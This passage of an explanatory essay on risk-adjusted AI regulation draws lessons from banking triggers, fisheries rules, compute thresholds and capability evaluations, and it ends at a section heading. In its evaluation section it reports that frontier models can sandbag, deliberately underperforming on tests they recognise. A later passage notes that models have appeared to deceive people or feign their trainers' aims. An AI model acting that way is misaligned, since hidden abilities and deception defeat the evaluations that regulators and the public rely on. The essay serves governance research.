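# What risk-adjusted regulation of AI needs in order to work: transparency, coordination, identifiable actors and precise controls

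## What risk-adjusted regulation is and which conditions it assumes

Risk-adjusted regulation is stricter where the assessed or measured risk is higher. For example, road law sets stricter requirements for drivers of fuel tankers than for drivers of family cars. Governments and companies now apply this idea to artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

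Risk-adjusted regulation appeals to legislators because nobody yet knows how large the risks of AI are. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait. Rules that tighten only as risk rises offer a way to avoid both errors, provided that somebody can assess the risk correctly and act on it.

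Such rules take two forms. Under fixed tiers, a legislator or regulator sorts activities into classes and assigns duties to each class. An activity's duties stay the same until somebody reclassifies it. Under a trigger, the rule names a condition in advance, usually a threshold on some measure, and the duty changes when that condition is met. A well-known trigger is in a US banking statute cited in *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008). The statute sets out which actions the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the insurer of bank deposits, should take when a bank's capital reaches particular levels.

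A tier fails when an activity becomes more dangerous but keeps its old label, while a trigger fails when the measurement comes late or captures the wrong thing. Many schemes combine tiers and triggers, and either can be graduated, with several levels of duty or sanction in order of severity.

### The cycle and the four conditions

Tiers and triggers depend on the same cycle. The regulator observes the activity, compares what it finds with a threshold or class boundary, and responds with a control measure, which can range from a reporting duty to a halt. It then checks whether the measure reduced the risk and revises the thresholds and measures accordingly. One cycle may take years under fixed tiers, but under a trigger it can take only as long as a developer needs to test a new model.

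English sea fishing shows how a fault at the start of the cycle spreads to the end. Fishing boats move over a huge area and land their catch at many places, and inspectors have the resources to check only a small share of vessels and landings. The authorities therefore relied on fishers to report their own catches, and the fishers under-reported extensively. Baldwin and Black draw on a 2003 report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, which found the number of undetected infringements "impossible to determine". Without knowing how many people broke the rules, the department in charge could not tell whether its enforcement worked or whether it needed new methods.

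Four conditions keep the cycle turning: transparency, identifiable actors, precise controls and coordination. Each protects different steps.

| Missing condition | Step that breaks | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Observe, later check | The regulator compares the threshold with a figure that the regulated party chose |
| Identifiable actors | Respond | The measure crosses the threshold, but the regulator has nobody to whom it can address an order |
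| Precise controls | Respond | The regulator can choose only between a warning that changes nothing and a ban that costs too much to use |
| Coordination | Respond, check | One regulator tightens its rules and the activity moves elsewhere; local figures improve while the total risk stays the same |

Even when all four conditions hold, a badly chosen threshold can undermine the comparison step, and the regulator may still decline to act.

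### The enforcement pyramid

One of the three main sources of these conditions is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), in which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite tried to settle a long dispute over whether companies obey only when they face tough sanctions or whether persuasion works better. They proposed that regulators start with persuasion. If a firm does not comply, the regulator moves up to a warning, then to civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the firm's licence and finally revocation. If the firm begins to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this sequence as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base. They drew a second pyramid for whole industries, which runs from self-regulation at the bottom to detailed commands with automatic punishment at the top.

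The pyramid is a graduated scheme in which the regulator escalates in response to the firm's conduct, not the level of risk. Baldwin and Black report that the legal scholar Karen Yeung objected to this because a cooperative firm that causes widespread harm gets gentle treatment, while an uncooperative firm that commits a minor breach gets harsh treatment. Risk-adjusted rules are also graduated, but they become stricter as the risk rises.

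They also share the ladder's assumptions. A regulator can respond to each change in a firm's behaviour only if the two interact repeatedly, and Baldwin and Black note that in some industries they interact too seldom. The regulator must also know the firm well enough to judge how it reacted to the regulator's last step, and whether it breaks the rules out of calculation or incompetence. Braithwaite himself later recommended deterrence for calculating firms and removal from the business for incompetent ones.

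Finally, the sanctions at the top of the pyramid have to be credible. The 2006 Macrory review of British penalties found that many regulators had no serious sanction in reserve, and courts often set fines too low to deter a calculating offender. A sanction too drastic to use is just as damaging. If a regulator's only sanction is to revoke a major utility's licence, nobody will believe the threat, because the public needs the water or electricity.

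Ayres and Braithwaite mostly pictured one regulator facing one firm. When Baldwin and Black studied enforcement at the UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs in 2005, they found several bodies in charge of the same problem. For example, the department, local authorities and the police all dealt with illegal waste dumping. Firms may then not know which regulator wants what, and the pyramid's careful signals turn into what Baldwin and Black call "white noise". This is an argument for coordination even within one country and one policy field.

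The pyramid can carry over only partly to severe AI risks. Baldwin and Black write that a regulator controlling potentially catastrophic risks may have to go straight to the higher levels. Escalation assumes that the first failure does tolerable damage and that a second encounter will follow. A scheme for such risks has to set triggers based on signs that a system could cause harm, so that the regulator can act before the harm occurs.

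### Risk scores and five regulatory tasks

In the 2000s, British regulators shifted their focus from a firm's attitude to the danger it poses. The Hampton Review of 2005 recommended that all regulatory agencies adopt a risk-based approach to enforcement, and this later became a statutory duty. *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) defines the approach as, at a minimum, targeting enforcement resources according to the risk that a firm poses to the regulator's objectives. Risk-based regulation in this sense is narrower than risk-adjusted regulation because it affects which firms are inspected without necessarily changing their legal obligations.

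A regulator using this method first decides what it wants to protect and how much risk it will tolerate. It then scores each firm on the inherent danger of its business and the quality of its management and controls. Some agencies use three traffic-light grades; the Financial Services Authority, which then supervised British finance, used fifteen categories. The regulator directs inspectors, and often sanctions, towards the firms with high scores. Black and Baldwin insist that these steps are not neutral or purely technical, because an agency that sets its tolerance for risk also decides which failures it thinks it can survive politically.

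A score does not tell the regulator what to do. Black and Baldwin make the point with two invented companies:

- Millco presents 80 units of risk. It has one site and cooperative managers, and £5,000 of enforcement work cuts its risk to 20 units.
- Scatterco presents 90 units. It has many sites and disorganised managers, and the same £5,000 cuts its risk only to 70.

A regulator that targets the higher score removes 20 units of risk when it could have removed 60 with the same money. Black and Baldwin therefore want regulators to assess a firm's danger and its amenability to regulation separately, so that a stubborn firm gets some of their attention but not all of it. The example also shows why precise controls matter, because the calculation requires knowing what each intervention will achieve. Black and Baldwin concede that regulators can seldom know this for rare and unusual events, because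 they have no run of past cases to estimate from. Catastrophic AI failures are events of this kind. This is a good reason to base AI rules on things that can be tested or counted, such as what a model can do or how much computation went into it, rather than on an estimated probability of disaster.

Some regulators do link the risk score to the response. In Australia and Canada, the agencies that supervised banks applied a particular intervention policy once they judged a firm to be high risk. Black and Baldwin found that most regulators had no such link, so a trigger in the strict sense was the exception even in fields with long experience of risk scoring.

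The financial crisis of 2007–2009 damaged the British approach's reputation, because many people concluded that it had failed to protect the public from the collapse of the banks. One lesson Black and Baldwin draw is that supervisors had looked at firms one by one and also needed to analyze risks across the whole financial system. An AI regulator that evaluates each model by itself could repeat the mistake, for example by missing what happens when many systems interact.

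Black and Baldwin divide regulation into five tasks: detecting undesirable or non-compliant behaviour, developing tools and strategies in response, enforcing them, assessing whether they work, and modifying them. The regulatory cycle described above is close to this list. Detection covers observation and comparison, while developing and enforcing the tools and strategies make up the response.

Separating the five tasks is useful because one method rarely serves them all equally well, and success at one can undermine another. Baldwin and Black warned in their earlier article that firms may stop talking to a regulator that prosecutes readily. The regulator then loses the information it needs for detection and assessment. This matters for AI because regulators learn much of what they know about dangerous models from the developers. A penalty that discourages frank reports therefore weakens detection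 in order to strengthen enforcement.

### Ostrom's principles for shared resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom came to similar conditions from another direction. Until the 1980s many scholars assumed that people who share a forest, a fishery or an irrigation system cannot manage it themselves, and that only government control or private ownership can save it. Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University collected case studies of communities that had managed it, some of them over very long periods. They found no common set of rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she proposed instead eight design principles that the lasting arrangements seemed to share:

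1. clear boundaries around both the users and the resource;
2. rules that suit local conditions and keep each user's costs in proportion to the benefits;
3. a say for the users in changing the rules;
4. monitoring of the resource and of the users' conduct, by people who answer to the users;
5. graduated sanctions, mild at first and heavier for serious or repeated offences;
6. cheap and quick ways to settle disputes;
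7. recognition by outside authorities of the users' right to organise;
8. for larger systems, nested institutions, in which small bodies work within bigger ones.

Four of these closely match the conditions for risk-adjusted regulation. A boundary around the users makes the actors identifiable, monitoring provides transparency, graduated sanctions are a form of precise control, and nested institutions provide coordination. They are meant to reduce uncertainty, because people keep to a limit when they can see who else is bound by it and whether those others comply.

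Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested Ostrom's design principles against the literature published since her book. They scored 91 studies from one (highly unsupportive) to five (highly supportive). Two people scored every study, and when they disagreed they used the lower score. The average was 3.73, a little below "moderately supportive". The 82 empirical studies were clearly more supportive than the nine abstract ones, which averaged 2.33, so the criticism came mostly from theory rather than field evidence. Support did not differ significantly between forests, fisheries, irrigation and pasture.

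They also drew 77 cases from the detailed studies, each a particular place with one resource or a closely related set. For each case they recorded whether the conditions of each principle were present and whether the community had managed the resource successfully over the long term. They split three of the principles in two so that they could, for instance, test the boundary around the users separately from the boundary around the resource. They then tested whether the conditions and success occurred together more often than chance would explain. For every principle, supportive cases outnumbered unsupportive ones by at least two to one. The association was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level for every principle except nested institutions, which was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Support was strong for clear boundaries around the users and moderate for boundaries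 around the resource.

This evidence is respectable but limited. The cases are those that scholars chose to write about, not a random sample. Many reports did not mention every principle, and Cox and colleagues left those entries blank. They tested each principle separately, so the result does not show which combination is enough, or whether the principles caused the success. The three reviewers also worked at Ostrom's university, although they tried to guard against bias by following each study's conclusions wherever these differed from their own impressions. Unfortunately for AI, the statistical support is weakest for nested institutions, the principle that bears most directly on coordination between companies, states and countries.

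How much of this applies to AI is a matter of judgement. Frontier developers resemble Ostrom's communities in that they are few and watch one another closely. But herders who ruin a pasture ruin their own living, while much of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on people who had no part in building it. Outsiders also can't observe a training run the way herders can count a neighbour's cows. Graduated sanctions work only if a first offence is survivable, which may not be true of AI. Cox and colleagues sometimes had to record the same community twice, as a historical success and as a modern case, because new pressures such as timber markets had unsettled arrangements that used to work. AI developers change their own circumstances far faster than timber markets changed villages. The cases suggest that a regulator who lacks boundaries, monitoring and graded sanctions should expect trouble,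 but they give no assurance that a regulator who has them will succeed with AI.

### The AI schemes

People working on AI governance adapted the trigger into what Holden Karnofsky calls an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A company can adopt such a commitment voluntarily, or a regulator can impose it.

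In his worked example, the "if" is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting that advice. It must also store the model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

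Karnofsky's main argument is political. People who expect such models soon and people who expect them never can sign the same commitment, because it requires little of the sceptics beyond the tests. With the commitment in place, testers also have a definite question to answer, and a company's security staff know what they must have ready and by when.

The hard part is establishing that X has happened. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which novices would build and release a real weapon with the model's help. Developers mostly use easier tests and argue that a model that fails them is far from having the dangerous capability. Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards already apply when a model comes near the threshold.

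Company safety frameworks put this into practice, but they differ in ways that matter for precise control. In the versions that Karnofsky compared in 2024, OpenAI graded capabilities from low to critical and allowed release only if the risk after safeguards was medium or below. Anthropic modelled its "AI safety levels" loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms and set stricter measures for each higher level. Google DeepMind defined critical capability levels but decided case by case which safeguards each level required, so its thresholds were more definite than its safeguards. Companies have since changed their terms.

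The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into risk tiers and sets a compute threshold for general-purpose models. It bans some uses, places heavy duties on high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and imposes fewer requirements on the rest. If training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and further duties apply.

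In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law mainly requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents, and it also extends protection for whistleblowers. The law took effect in January 2026.

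New York's governor signed an amended version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and it takes effect in January 2027. The amendments moved it closer to the Californian law, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) singles out the Illinois law's requirement that an independent third party audit developers' safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction imposes. The annual audits begin in 2028, according to *United States*, a survey of the emerging rules by the lawyer Jonathan Tam.

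The similarity of the three laws is a modest form of coordination. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that each law also lets developers meet some state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. Congress, however, has not yet enacted a comprehensive framework.

All three concentrate on the first step of the cycle. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, defends that choice by arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Ziosi describes the Californian version as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies gain powers to check their claims. In California, the developer's own framework therefore sets both the danger threshold (the "if")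 and the response when a model crosses it (the "then").

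## Choosing a trigger that gives warning in time

A trigger helps only if it goes off early enough for somebody to prevent the harm, and that depends mostly on what it measures. The measure should rise and fall with the risk, and change before the damage happens. An outsider should be able to take the reading, because a company that must pay for the response has a reason to report a favourable figure. It should also be hard for a company to improve the reading without reducing the danger.

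Few measures meet all four requirements. A count of people injured follows the risk closely but comes too late. A developer's private judgement may come early, but nobody else can check it. The computation used in training is easy to count and known before release, but it is only loosely related to what the model can do.

### False alarms and missed alarms

The regulator must also decide how sensitive the trigger should be. In an invented example, 300 of 8,000 banks will fail within two years. A sensitive trigger flags 90 per cent of the failing banks and 5 per cent of the healthy ones, so the regulator catches 270 failing banks but intervenes needlessly at 385 healthy ones. A less sensitive trigger flags 70 per cent of the failing banks and 1 per cent of the healthy ones, so the regulator intervenes needlessly at only 77 banks but misses 90 that fail.

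Moving the threshold reduces either false alarms or missed alarms but increases the other, and only a better measure can reduce both. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes these harms in banking. Healthy banks may take expensive steps they didn't need, either in response to a false alarm or to avoid one. After a missed alarm, a bank failure can drain the deposit insurance fund and damage the economy.

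For severe AI risks, a missed alarm could do far more harm than a false one, which favours sensitive triggers. But a company that has halted work for several false alarms will resist halting again. The regulator can ease this problem by requiring a less disruptive response, such as further testing, at the sensitive trigger, and a halt only when the evidence of danger is clearer.

### Prompt corrective action in American banks

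American banking provides a well-documented test of triggers. A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. After the savings and loan crisis, critics blamed regulators for acting too slowly against failing banks. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls.

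The scheme has five categories. The table combines the ratios GAO reported in 2011 with those in eCFR's *Capital measures and capital category definitions*, the government's online text of the rule for Federal Reserve member banks, as of June 2026.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital, 2011 | Tier 1 capital, 2026 | Common equity tier 1, 2026 | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
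| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | below 8% | below 4% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | below 6% | below 3% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | | |

Tier 1 is the core of a bank's capital, mainly shareholders' equity. The leverage ratio divides it by the bank's average total assets, while the other ratios in the first four rows divide capital by assets weighted for risk. A bank must meet every ratio to count as well or adequately capitalised. An undercapitalised bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital. Regulators must generally close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days.

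The scheme had its first serious test in the financial crisis, and the results were poor. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. Another 25 banks failed without crossing a capital trigger. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of assets for failed banks that went through the process and 29.1 per cent for those that did not. After GAO allowed for the banks' financial condition before they failed, the process appeared to reduce losses by one to three percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

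The main reason is that capital falls late. A bank has a problem as soon as borrowers stop paying, but its capital may not fall until it records the losses. At the banks that later failed, bad loans and repossessed property rose from 0.72 per cent of assets in early 2006 to 3.18 per cent at the end of 2007, when the figure for healthy banks was 1 per cent. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. By the time a bank's capital crossed the line, it was often too late to save much, and nearly half of the banks that failed after crossing it had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. Forty per cent of the failed banks in the process entered it at one of the two lowest levels, so the milder steps had no chance to work.

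GAO tested whether other figures would have given more warning. It built a statistical model from indicators that researchers had identified in the 1990s, including earnings, bad loans, easily sold securities and reliance on unstable funding. As of early 2008, the average estimated chance of failure within a year was about 20 per cent for the banks that would fail without crossing a capital trigger, compared with about 3 per cent for healthy banks. The model therefore improved on the capital triggers for these banks, and GAO did not choose most of the indicators with hindsight. But if the estimate is accurate, about four in five banks with a 20 per cent score would survive the year, so a regulator who closed them all would usually be wrong. The score is better used to decide when to inspect a bank or limit its risky lending.

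GAO's 1991 *Bank Supervision* had already found that capital typically lagged behind a bank's problems, and it called for a "tripwire system" tied to specific unsafe practices. Congress nevertheless based the mandatory steps on capital and gave regulators discretion over problems such as poor management and bad loans. A capital ratio appeals to legislators because it is a single number that banks already report. In February 2007, shortly before the crisis, GAO repeated that capital was a lagging indicator.

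A better indicator would have worked only if regulators had also been required to act on it. Regulators had put 82.5 per cent of the 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed on a watch list within two years of failure, with a median warning of 631 days. But among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action outside the capital scheme until the last 180 days before failure. Regulators did not have to act on the early warnings, and the trigger that did require action came late.

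The capital triggers did have some value. Regulators told GAO that many banks held extra capital to stay clear of them, and that the fixed rules helped state officials close banks despite pressure to spare them. GAO recommended that regulators consider adding earlier triggers, and 26 of 28 respondents in its survey of specialists thought one based on asset quality would help. The rule in force in 2026 has higher Tier 1 ratios and an extra measure of equity, but every automatic threshold is still a capital ratio. The Federal Reserve may treat a bank as one category lower for other problems, such as an uncorrected poor rating for asset quality, but it must first give the bank notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

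### Guidance in banking, a formula in fishing

Bank regulators also use a non-binding trigger. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, designed the countercyclical buffer to make banks hold extra capital when lending across a country grows dangerously fast. The guide for setting the buffer is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between the ratio of private credit to national output and its long-term trend. Under the Committee's guidance, the buffer starts when the gap reaches two percentage points and rises to 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets when the gap reaches ten.

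National authorities make the final decision. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a proposal to adapt banking rules to AI, calls this "guided discretion", meaning that the authority must respond publicly to the figure but may set a different buffer. This freedom helps avoid the false alarms an automatic rule would cause, since healthy financial development can produce the same gap as a reckless credit boom. But it also means that an authority under political pressure can always find a reason to wait.

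The countries that fish for southern bluefin tuna chose a tighter rule. In 2011, with the spawning stock at roughly 5 per cent of its unfished size, their joint commission adopted a formula that converts data on the stock into a total catch limit for the next three years. Scientists had tested candidate formulas in computer simulations, under many assumptions about how the fish breed and how accurate the data were. The members therefore settled most of the argument about how to respond before they knew the results of the next survey. They could still depart from the formula in exceptional circumstances.

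The aim was to rebuild the stock to 20 per cent of its unfished level by 2035. According to the commission's 2020 assessment, the stock had reached about that level, while the catch limit rose from about 10,400 tonnes in 2012 to about 17,600 in 2018. The recovery can't all be credited to the rule, because the members had cut their catches before adopting it. The commission's first formula used the catch rates of Japanese boats and an aerial survey of young fish. Its successor added genetic methods that let scientists estimate the stock while relying less on what fishers report.

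Tuna stocks change over years, and biologists can simulate them reasonably well. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI capabilities turn into harm. AI regulators can still copy the order of work by testing the trigger against bad data and wrong assumptions, then agreeing on the response, and only then taking the reading.

### Compute thresholds and algorithmic progress

A compute threshold is the simplest AI trigger, and laws also use it to decide which developers they cover. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a plan for halting dangerous training runs worldwide, points out that computation can be counted objectively and that a regulator can act on it before a dangerous capability appears. A compute threshold can also cover dangers that a test would miss because its designers hadn't thought of them. Some proposals add a limit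 on the speed of a computer cluster, such as 10^20 operations per second, which a regulator could apply before training begins.

The trouble is that developers keep finding better training methods, so a model of a given ability needs less computation each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year.

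That range matters for the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose a model with some worrying ability takes exactly 10^25 operations to train today. At the low estimate, a developer could produce an equally able model with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. At the high estimate, the figures are about 1.7 × 10^23 and 2.8 × 10^21. The requirement would fall to a tenth of its original level in about two years at the low estimate and in less than seven months at the high one.

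Regulators can lower the threshold to keep pace, but then they have to watch more developers and smaller clusters. Barnett warns that in the extreme case, where someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, supervision by compute would probably become unworkable. Developers can also improve a finished model's results by letting it compute for longer on each problem, which does not add to its training compute. This matters less if a dangerous amount of such computation requires a large cluster that regulators already monitor.

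Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold using a broad set of capability tests. If a model reached a given score with less computation than earlier models had needed, the panel would lower the threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already change the figure through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. The proposal is sensible, but it makes the compute threshold depend partly on capability tests. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that these tests are imprecise and ask for a substantial safety margin.

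### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation measures something closer to the danger itself. To assess whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, testers can measure how well it helps with similar but safe tasks. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes testing for capabilities that could plausibly cause tens of billions of dollars or more in damage and whose safeguards would be hard to put in place. Fraud is a weaker candidate by these criteria, because banks could improve their defences after the first incidents, before the losses became too large.

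Developers mostly use easy tests, which are informative only while models fail them. A model that can answer exam questions about pathogens may still be unable to guide an amateur through months of laboratory work, so passing the test doesn't show whether it could provide that help.

Karnofsky proposes the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In the weapons example, it would test whether an amateur with only the model's help could complete a harmless task as difficult as producing the weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive, but developers could rely on cheaper tests as long as they could argue that a model that fails those would also fail the limit eval. A model that passed the limit eval might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test could show that. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong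 possibility of danger and act.

Testers have been running out of hard tasks. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), a talk by the policy director of METR, gives an example. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, spent months designing AI research tasks that experts from leading laboratories could work on for eight hours. Language models already did about as well on them as the experts did in their first two hours. Painter expected that models might soon master tasks of that length, and the newest models have since become too capable for many older test suites to measure. Once a model passes every test in a suite, testers know only that its ability is above the highest level the suite can measure.

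A low score can mislead too. Mehta cites experiments from 2024 which showed that frontier models can underperform on tests that they recognise, a behaviour known as sandbagging. The result of an evaluation may therefore be false even when an independent tester runs it and the developer is entirely honest. Bank inspections do not have this problem, because managers may misreport the figures but the loans themselves do not react to the inspection. Sandbagging is also a dangerous source of error, because an ability that the test misses sets off no alarm.

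Painter concludes that developers will find it increasingly hard to argue that a model is safe because it lacks an ability. He suggests that some triggers may have to rest on how people use the models or on reports of incidents. Those triggers would avoid artificial test conditions, but they would give later warning, and incident reports may come only after harm. A regulator would do better to use them alongside evaluations than in place of them.

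### How much warning is enough

Even an accurate trigger comes too late if the response takes longer than the danger takes to grow. The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose that a measure of capability doubles every 4 months, and that a developer needs 12 months after the trigger to build the required safeguards. The measure doubles three times while the work goes on:

2^(12/4) = 2^3 = 8

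The measure is therefore 8 times higher when the response arrives. If the safeguards must be ready by the time the measure reaches 80, the trigger has to go off at 10.

Infrequent testing widens the gap. If testers examine the model only every six months, up to 18 months could pass between the model crossing the trigger and the response. The measure could grow about 23-fold in that time, so the trigger would have to be set at about 3.5. With continuous testing, the trigger could be set at 40 if the developer prepared in advance and needed only 4 months to respond.

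Real capabilities grow less smoothly than the formula assumes, and a sudden jump would leave less time than it predicts. Nobody knows exactly where the dangerous level lies, either. Still, the calculation shows that a threshold has little meaning without a stated response time. A regulator that can respond faster can also set a higher threshold and get fewer false alarms.

### Mehta's compute-at-risk

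Mehta tries to repair the compute threshold by combining it with other information. His scheme covers the systems that AI laboratories use internally, which often include their most capable models. It is macro-prudential, a banking term for rules that watch for risks building up across a whole industry as well as inside each firm. He proposes a score called Effective Compute-at-Risk, or ECAR:

ECAR = C × A × R

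C is the effective computation used to train the model. A is its autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system the industry has seen so far. R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect if it behaved badly, measured against the most widely deployed model. A powerful model in a sealed environment would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value of R for highly capable models and requires a new score whenever a model's reach changes.

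His worked example is an imaginary research assistant inside a large laboratory. The developer spent 3 × 10^26 operations on training. The assistant has many tools and a lasting memory but can't release code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it writes to a software pipeline that feeds other systems, so its reach is 0.15:

3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

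Mehta's strictest tier begins at 5 × 10^25, so on these figures the assistant would escape it. The values are uncertain, however. Autonomy could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85, and reach from 0.10 to 0.25. Mehta uses the top of each range:

3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25

The assistant now falls into the strictest tier. This is meant to discourage secrecy, because a developer that discloses less gets a wider range and a higher score. Mehta attributes the result to partial disclosure of the assistant's tools, which widens the range for autonomy. But raising autonomy alone to 0.85 gives about 3.8 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, while raising reach alone to 0.25 gives about 5.3 × 10^25, which is above it. In this example the outcome depends on reach, and a developer would gain most by disputing the reach value.

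Two further measures set how much testing the assistant needs. Testers have spent 1,680 hours trying to make it misbehave, but Mehta gives less weight to testers who depend on the developer or have limited access:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
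| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The assistant falls well short of the 1,000 weighted hours that the strictest tier requires. It also scores 0.62 for how consistently it behaves safely under pressure, below the required 0.75. The laboratory must therefore isolate it more tightly from the network, stop it from writing to the software pipeline until an independent audit, freeze its expansion and arrange further outside tests.

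Mehta says all these thresholds and weights are illustrative and need calibration in a pilot. He would also track how fast the combined scores of the leading laboratories rise and tighten controls during a surge, much as regulators use the credit-to-GDP gap to guide the countercyclical buffer. The controls could tighten immediately if a model crossed a dangerous-capability threshold.

The scheme works well as a trigger because it gives weight to what a model can reach and rewards disclosure and independent testing. It is weaker at resisting gaming, because somebody has to judge autonomy and reach. Mehta recommends standard tables for assigning the values, publication of both the laboratory's score and the standardised one, and third-party audits. Banks have gamed their own risk weights in a similar way, and the Basel Committee responded by limiting how far a bank's internal model can reduce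 them.

The scales are also relative, so the older assistant's autonomy score falls when a more autonomous system appears, although the assistant is no safer than before. "Effective" compute usually means computation adjusted for better algorithms. That adjustment would counter some of the erosion described above, but it would be very rough because it would rely on estimates between 3 and 60 a year. Mehta acknowledges that AI has no equivalent of a bank's balance sheet to audit, and that a critic could accuse him of importing "the appearance of rigour". His measures are worth testing, but they are not yet a sound basis for legal duties.

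### Triggers that have already been crossed

Better measurement may not help if developers pass each trigger and carry on. In 2020, a developer might have promised to pause if a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its trainers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. One view is that companies should act as if they had made that promise, and pause until safety researchers agree on suitable safeguards. Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed the line would not justify continuing, because a trigger is meant to prompt action while the danger is still only possible.

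This hypothetical example shows how easily people redefine a warning sign once it appears, though it is not evidence that any company broke its word. A behaviour that seemed alarming in advance looks ordinary when the model that shows it is in use and no disaster has followed.

Karnofsky regards early triggers as informed guesses that developers should refine as they learn more about threats, tests and safeguards. A thorough analysis could take years, while capabilities advance. Some early guesses will be wrong, and a company that treated every one as permanent might halt useful work over a behaviour that turned out to be harmless. Bank capital illustrates the opposite danger, because Congress and the regulators kept it as an indicator after repeated warnings gave them good reason to think it was late.

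This reply is persuasive only if there is a reason to revise the threshold other than that a valuable model has just crossed it, such as new evidence that the test measures the wrong thing. A regulator can check for such a reason by requiring the developer to publish its evidence and apply the original safeguards until an outside body has approved the new threshold.

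## How risk information reaches the regulator

A trigger only works if its reading reaches someone who can act on it. Regulators can get risk information by reading what companies publish, receiving confidential reports, carrying out inspections, or taking measurements that don't need the company's help.

| Channel | Who holds the information | Why they might withhold it | How the regulator could tell |
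|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer | Rivals, attackers and opposing lawyers can read it too | Compare the published text with internal documents, or hear from an employee |
| Confidential reporting | The developer or its staff | They fear a penalty, or never noticed the incident | Look for incidents that victims reported and the developer did not |
| Inspection | The developer, until an inspector asks | The inspector may find a violation or leak a secret | Choose the records and systems to examine instead of accepting a selection |
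| Independent measurement | The regulator or outside scientists | Nobody has to hand it over, but a company can hide the activity | Compare the measurement with the company's own figures |

A developer may also lack part of the information. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which the developer knows a model's common failures but not how customers will use it. A bank using the model knows its own business but may never hear about those failures. Companies in between often withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons, or don't realise they have created a risk. Some risks appear only when parts from several companies interact. A regulator that questions one company may therefore get an incomplete answer even if the company is honest.

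### Confidential reporting in aviation

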